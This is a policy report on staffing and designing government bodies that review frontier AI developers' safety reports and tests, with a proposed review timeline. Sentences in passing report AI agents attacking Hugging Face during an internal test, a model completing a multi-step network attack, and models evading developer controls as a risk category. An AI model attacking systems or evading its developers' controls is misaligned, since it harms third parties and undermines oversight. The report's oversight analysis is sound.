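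Under OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal testing before release, the government could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testers had enough staff and tools to keep up.

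The range of skills also sets a minimum size for the team. Having two people for each of the seven skills would let colleagues check each other's judgment and let one step aside from reviewing a former employer. That would take 14 people, or perhaps ten, since some people have more than one skill. Ten is still more than the starting calculation requires, so specialists at a small regulator would probably have too little reading to fill their time. They could use the rest to help with tests and investigations.

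### Testing and investigation take more people

The US think tank IFP has estimated what the government's testing centre, CAISI, would need for all the work the Trump administration has given it. IFP puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, nine full-time document reviewers would cost about $3 million a year.

Testing is far more expensive. IFP's full version of the centre would cost $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI progress at home and abroad. That $38.3 million would pay for about 110 people if nearly all of it went on staff. IFP notes that when a model fails a question, evaluators have to search through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a faulty question was the cause.

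IFP expects the centre to need fewer engineers after the first few years, because tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That looks too optimistic, at least for hacking tests, since the UK's AI Security Institute needed harder networks within months of a model completing its 32-step attack. A regulator should probably plan to keep the engineers who build its tests.

Investigations are harder to predict. If investigating a break-in took five people a year, it would use 60 person-months, three-quarters of the time needed to read ten documents twice. Two such cases would take more time than all the reading and would probably need the same engineers and lawyers.

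### What the regulators have

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including more than 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts of the unit's staff are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that puts the number at about 40.

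The AI Office as a whole is growing. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that it was still recruiting as enforcement began. If the New York Times figure is up to date, few of the new staff had joined the safety unit by late September.

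Many of the new staff may never review a frontier developer's plan. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes an earlier plan to hire 53 people to help centralise enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under official supervision. The office's staff total also includes administrative assistants and lawyers, according to the European Commission's website.

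The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger, with around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But it does not enforce any law on AI developers, so it cannot fine a company for a misleading answer.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP puts the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million because it also counts part of a government loan. At the cost per technical employee that IFP uses, those sums would pay for roughly 30 to 40 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

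*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The requested budget is close to IFP's estimate of $26 million for a limited version of the centre that would run only basic tests. In January, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

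Extra money might not get the centre many people who can review safety plans. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents and partnerships with industry. The teams have many of the skills needed to check a test, but none specialises in safety arguments or investigations. At the end of September 2026, none of the six was hiring.

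California and New York do not seem to have published a headcount for this work. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the attorney general can find trial lawyers for a major case, but it gives little indication of who reads the frameworks. Large developers will pay the running costs of New York's office, so it may be able to grow without competing for money in the state budget.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
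|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | About 250 in August 2025 | No official total; perhaps 30 to 40, judging by its budget |
| Technical staff | Most of the safety unit | Over 100 | No official figure |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Most nationalities for many technical jobs | US citizens |
| Power over developers | Can demand answers, test models and impose fines | Relies on cooperation | Relies on cooperation |

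### Pay, delays and nationality rules

In autumn 2025, Transformer found the AI Office advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these jobs are better paid than they look. But no public salary can match pay at the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than $1 million a year.

The British institute has gone further to compete for staff. It adds a technical allowance to normal civil service pay, and most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the allowance accounts for £70,395 of the £145,000. That salary was about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, over 60% more than the highest EU salary. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025.

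Hiring is also slow in Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the process took several months and that some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. The AI Office closed applications for its lead scientific adviser in December 2024, but by the following autumn it still had not filled the post or found a head for the safety unit.

The office also missed its growth target. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to at least 160. About half a year after that deadline, Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140". Departures may explain part of the gap.

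Only EU citizens can work at the AI Office, so it cannot hire an American or British engineer with experience at a frontier developer. It also faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts and that many of them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The office has still recruited well-qualified people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute.

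Britain's rules are looser. The British institute considers applicants of any nationality for the programme manager job, but the successful candidate must pass a security check and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. An engineer who has spent those years in California might therefore struggle to qualify. Such checks are reasonable for staff who handle dangerous models, but they exclude some of the people with the most knowledge of those models.

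Low pay is probably the most expensive of these problems to fix, and slow hiring the cheapest. A bigger salary budget does not help if a good applicant accepts another job in the fourth month of recruitment. The EU could also relax its citizenship rule for a few technical posts, though it would have to decide how far to trust foreign nationals with unredacted safety plans.

### Whether the EU needs 200 people

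Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. The Commission had proposed far fewer. In autumn 2026, according to Uuk's newsletter, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

A staff of 200 does not seem excessive for the compliance unit, though reading safety plans alone would not justify it. Reviewing even 40 documents in full would take only 27 people. By a rough estimate, the whole job would take about 160: 14 reviewers, 110 people to develop and run tests (the number IFP's budget would pay for), 15 for three investigations, and one support worker for every six of these. The unit also has duties under the AI Act that are unrelated to frontier models.

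The estimate depends mostly on how much testing the AI Office does itself. It would need far fewer people if it relied on other bodies for most of its tests. But a safety unit of about 40 looks too small for the office to check the most important claims itself, particularly while it is also handling the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins.

### Who can review a plan

A regulator's headcount includes people who have never reviewed a safety plan. Someone with a cybersecurity background may be excellent at testing whether a model can break into a network but have no practice at finding a missing premise in a plan's argument. New recruits also need time to learn how each developer works.

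A headcount also doesn't show whether a body has stable leadership. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the US commerce secretary in August about turnover at the testing centre, where one head had lost the job after four days and the next had resigned after three months. Staff without a stable leader may do good technical work but have nobody to decide whether to publish it or challenge a company.

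Good experts may also be unable to use what other parts of government know. Khan points out that US agencies have classified intelligence and knowledge of biological and other weapons, but lack workable arrangements for sharing them with model testers. For example, a biologist without the right clearance cannot use a secret assessment to judge whether a model's advice is dangerous.

A regulator could test its reviewers' ability. It could give several of them a week to review Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case separately, then compare their doubts with the 20 that the outside reviewers published. It could then give them the questions from Anthropic's staff survey and see who notices the problem with the lowest answer. If nobody does, the regulator lacks skills it needs, however many people it employs.

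## Ways to organise the reviewing body

A government can divide the work of reading, questioning, testing, deciding and punishing in several ways. It could give all of it to a specialist regulator, have a technical institute advise a separate enforcer, license private auditors, or place its own evaluators inside the companies. Its choice determines who must respond to a reviewer's findings. A reviewer may notice within an hour that Anthropic's staff survey could not be used to distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% one, but this achieves little unless somebody has to act on it.

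Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, combine these designs in different ways. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
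| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

The invented 4% hacking score, behind which the company has a 60% result that it left out, shows where each design might fail.

### A specialist regulator

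The EU's AI Office is the closest existing example of a regulator with its own reviewers and testers. Suppose a reviewer there notices that the model report omits the number of attempts. An engineer in the same unit can explain why that matters, and a lawyer can formally request the number within days. The company must then disclose the 60% result or risk a fine. If its reply is inadequate, the office can test the model.

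The case is most likely to stall between the reply and the test, while the office shows that its requests were not enough and consults the member states. The company can release the model in the meantime.

The MONITOR Act would reverse the effect of delay by barring developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. An unanswered question would hold up the release, so the developer would have a strong reason to answer quickly. But an overworked regulator would also hold up releases, and developers would complain to politicians about it.

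*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a less drastic arrangement, in which the regulator would set minimum standards and could intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt review by a court. It could never lower a standard it had set. This would protect the public from a gradual weakening of standards, but it could also leave the regulator with a bad standard it can't relax, such as a required score on a test that later turns out to measure the wrong thing.

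### An adviser and a separate enforcer

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then evaluate the model without first showing that its information requests fell short.

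The panel would struggle to justify an alert over the 4% score, because failing to state the number of attempts is a reason to doubt a document but hardly shows a concrete risk. The panel also cannot demand the test records itself. It has to send a substantiated request to the Commission, which decides whether to pass it on to the company. The Commission does not have to act on an alert either. The panel therefore seems better suited to warning about a dangerous model than to questioning a weak report.

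California divides the work between two existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The attorney general seeks the penalties. An official is responsible for reading incident reports, but neither office has a duty to check the published summary in which the 4% score would appear.

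Even if an analyst at the Office of Emergency Services reads the summary and has doubts, SB 53 provides no way to check them and no procedure for passing them to the attorney general's lawyers. Those lawyers would then have to decide whether a suspicion was enough to justify using their general powers. The case could stall when the analyst first reads the summary, when it is handed over, or when the lawyers decide whether to investigate.

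*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the less developed part for now, and the report acknowledges that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

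If a government gives advice and enforcement to separate bodies, the enforcer should have to answer each written referral from the technical body by a fixed date, with its decision and reasons. This would stop the enforcer from ignoring referrals while leaving it free to disagree with them.

### A mandatory test with a deadline

OpenAI wants the US government's testing centre to advise without enforcing. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, the centre would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

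In the hacking example, the government's testers would probably find that the model can solve far more than 4% of the tasks. The company could publish that finding, disagree with it and still release the model on schedule. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised evaluation, which would give the company a reason to take the test but not to do well on it.

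Developers could also release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the test would bind least when the centre was busiest, as Khan warns. That is true even of an agency with enough staff for an average month. Suppose developers submit two models a month on average, at unrelated times, and the agency has to test each one in the month it arrives. If X models arrive and the agency can test c of them, the share that goes untested is:

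E[max(X − c, 0)] / 2, where X follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2

A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate.

| Models the agency can test in a month | Share released untested |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 4% |

An agency with exactly enough capacity for the average number of submissions would miss more than a quarter of the models. It would need twice that capacity to miss fewer than one in twenty. Real releases probably cluster more than assumed here, since rivals often respond to each other's launches. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model when the testers were overloaded.

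OpenAI proposes that the duty begin only when the centre has enough expertise and capacity. That would prevent the worst failures at the start, but not the problems caused by a busy month later on. Khan suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension is cheaper, but it should be short and available only once for each model. Otherwise, an underfunded agency could delay releases indefinitely.

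### Licensed private auditors

Most American proposals give private organisations at least part of the reviewing work. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. OpenAI proposes an annual audit of whether each large developer has complied with its safety requirements, and separate technical assessments by certified organisations.

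The White House has moved faster, through an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. Under it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Officials and the companies set that deadline on 3 December, leaving only four weeks to find qualified people and agree what they may see.

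An auditor with access to the test logs could discover the 60% result quickly. The response would then depend on whom the auditor has to tell. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators must report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk has to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An understated hacking score might not qualify, because it shows that the report is wrong but not that an attack is imminent.

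Under this draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A test that strict makes sense for an emergency order, but the regulator should hear about a misleading score whether or not the test is met.

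The scope of the audit can stop a case even earlier. Under OpenAI's proposal, an annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan points out that this would not test whether a published report was complete or its redactions were reasonable. If the framework required only "appropriate" elicitation, the company might pass. The audit might also take place ten months after the release.

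Supporters argue that private auditors can adapt more quickly than legislation. In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve the auditors' methods, but if AI companies choose their own auditors, it could also reward those who require less of them.

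Supervising so few auditors is awkward too. If five developers each have one audit a year and the government rechecks a random 20% of them, it rechecks one audit a year. An auditor with one client would be rechecked once every five years on average. Rechecking every audit would solve this, but the government would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the auditors. Khan argues that the US government uses certified private assessors for cloud computing because there are too many products for officials to assess themselves, and that this reason is weak when there are only about five frontier developers.

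### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company, because a voluntary scheme would cover only the companies that agree to it.

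An evaluator on site who doubted the result of the hacking test could open its log and see the other runs, or ask the engineer who ran it. Every other design would take longer to produce this evidence. On-site evaluators can also examine models unknown outside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review triggered by a release would have come too late to examine it.

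The case could stall if the evaluator has no right to see the relevant system or has to send findings through the company's lawyers. It could also stall with the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to block a release and might be reluctant to overrule a large company on the word of a junior evaluator. A written finding with a deadline for the secretary's reply would at least leave a record.

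Evaluators who share an office with engineers may start to see problems as the engineers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at plants and limits this danger by moving them to another site after no more than seven years. Two years would be a more sensible limit in AI, where a company's models and staff change much faster.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

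| Design | Main strength | Where the doubtful score is most likely to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist regulator | Reviewers, lawyers and testers work together | Between the company's reply and a test |
| Institute and separate enforcer | Technical judgment is independent of enforcement | At the handover |
| Licensed auditors | Can draw on expertise outside government | In the auditor's report to its client |
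| Evaluators inside companies | Quick access to records and staff | At the decision to overrule the company |

A specialist regulator that keeps some evaluators on site is probably the best choice, because there are so few frontier developers and this arrangement has the fewest handovers. An outside panel should be able to challenge the regulator's conclusions. Private auditors would be most useful for routine checks, such as whether access records match a company's security policy, since established firms already do similar work in other industries.

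### Delay, secrecy and duplicated demands

Developers have reasonable objections to these arrangements. A month's delay loses a company money and customers. It can also reduce safety, because a model that finds security flaws also helps defenders fix them. Developers release small updates often, and repeating every test for each one would be wasteful. OpenAI therefore asks for clear thresholds that determine when a new version needs another evaluation. A regulator could agree to this, provided the developer still reports every change and does not decide alone which changes require one.

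The policy director of NetChoice, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. The attacks on METR's systems show that this risk is real, but it is a better reason to let reviewers read sensitive material on the company's premises than to withhold it from them.

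Duplicate reporting is the easiest complaint to fix. A company could have to report a single serious incident separately to New York, California and the EU, each with its own deadline. A shared form for the basic facts would remove most of the repetition, and each authority could add its own questions.

OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall.

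Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a narrower clause in the July version, which covered new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Khan had warned that if Congress removed the state laws before the federal tests existed, there would be no working system in the meantime. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying any override until the federal regulator had completed a set number of reviews.

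### Capture and who pays

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees, which can happen without corruption. Khan argues that a credible testing body has to hire from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, so some movement of staff between the two is almost unavoidable.

The author notes to *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but officials may soon seek jobs at the companies they question.

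Officials should not review a former employer, or negotiate for a job with a company while handling its case. A long ban on joining the industry afterwards is harder to justify, because it would put off applicants who are already accepting much lower pay. A ban of a few months, plus a public register of where former reviewers now work, might be a fair compromise.

Companies can also influence a regulator through its tests. OpenAI wants the testing centre to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, using data the developers supply. Khan points out that whoever defines such a measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. She recommends published methods, independent checks on them, and a public body with the final say.

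Payment is the best-studied of these problems. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then cut their emissions.

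The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Pollution readings are also far easier to recheck than safety arguments. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their auditors. Anthropic's draft lets companies pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results. But a developer can pay an auditor in full for a critical report and then hire a different one the next year. The regulator could instead choose the auditors and pay them with a levy it collects from developers.

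### Secrets, insiders and other governments

A regulator should hold as few secrets as it can. A company could keep the full test logs in its own secure room, where reviewers would read them, and give the regulator only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If a dispute arose later, the regulator could use the hash to check that the company had produced the same files. The hash cannot show that the logs were complete, so reviewers would still need to compare them with other records, such as computing bills.

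Employees are often the only people who know that a document is incomplete. An engineer who ran the ten-attempt test could expose the 4% score in one message. But SB 53 might not protect an engineer in another team who saw the result. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential online channel for insiders since November 2025.

Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to turn into law, because Congress can copy existing statutes on corporate fraud. But OpenAI would protect reports about "severe risks" without defining the term. An employee should not have to predict a catastrophe to be protected, so the law could also protect anyone who reasonably believes that the company has given a regulator or auditor false or incomplete information. It should cover contractors and the auditors' own staff, who may see the same evidence.

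Whistleblower rewards would probably matter less than confidentiality. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% reward would be $300,000, much less than many engineers at these companies earn in a year.

Regulators also need to share findings across borders, since developers sell the same models in many countries. OpenAI suggests that the network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared methods. Any regulator can already read published results, such as the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Confidential evidence is harder to share because each body has its own secrecy rules. Competition authorities deal with this problem by asking merging companies to sign waivers that let agencies in different countries discuss the same files. Many companies agree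 because it saves them from answering the same questions twice. An AI regulator could ask developers for a similar waiver with each model report.

### A model procedure

The following procedure combines evidence on AI reviews and other industries. No regulator has used the whole procedure. The time limits are estimates, counted in calendar days from the date the regulator receives a model report, and they assume the report arrives at least 28 days before release.

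| Step | Owner | Time limit | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check: accept the report, or return it with a list of what is missing | Case manager | Day 2 | Moderate: case studies, including BP's spill plan and the Google DeepMind safety case |
| Written questions about vague or doubtful claims | Lead reviewer | Send by day 5; company replies by day 9 | Moderate: many studies of US securities reviews, none of them randomised |
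| Evidence request for named records | Lawyer, working with an engineer | Send by day 11; company replies by day 16 | Moderate: METR's reviews of Anthropic show what private records can reveal |
| Test of the claims that matter most | Head of testing | Start by day 5; finish by day 23 | Limited: government testers can do it, but have not shown that they catch understated abilities before release |
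| Finding, with the company's reply | Head of review | Draft by day 25; final by day 28; publish by day 45 | Limited: other companies seem to learn from published securities letters |
| Escalation to a restriction, a lawsuit or a fine | Senior official outside the review team | Decide within two days of a referral, at any stage | Moderate: banks fixed most deficiencies when regulators set deadlines and threatened penalties |

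In the case of the 4% score, the case manager would notice on day 2 that the report doesn't state the number of attempts, and the company would add that there was one attempt. On day 5 the lead reviewer would ask whether anyone had made more attempts, and the company might reply that staff had done some "exploratory" runs. The lawyer would demand the records of every run, which would reveal the 60% result by day 16. The testing team, working since day 5, would have its own figure a week later. The senior official could then decide what to do before the release.

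The review period should pause while a company's report is incomplete or its reply is late, so that the company gains nothing from being slow. If the regulator is late, it should get one 14-day extension and have to publish the reason. This only works where the law stops a company from releasing a model during the review. Elsewhere, the regulator can report publicly that the company released the model with questions unanswered.

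If officials have only a week, as they may under the EU's Code, they could check the plan for completeness on the first day, send questions on the second and run an existing test while they wait for answers. They would request evidence and make their full finding after the release. The AI Office has the power to take each step, subject to the AI Act's conditions for evaluating or blocking a model. California's officials could check documents and send questions today, but a company could ignore the questions unless the attorney general opened an investigation.

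The time limits are the least certain part. The early steps seem feasible for experienced reviewers, given how quickly METR commented on one of Anthropic's drafts. The test is more likely to run late, especially if the model needs tools the regulator has not used before. A regulator could check the limits by timing a trial run, with the developer's agreement, on a model already on sale, before any release depends on them.
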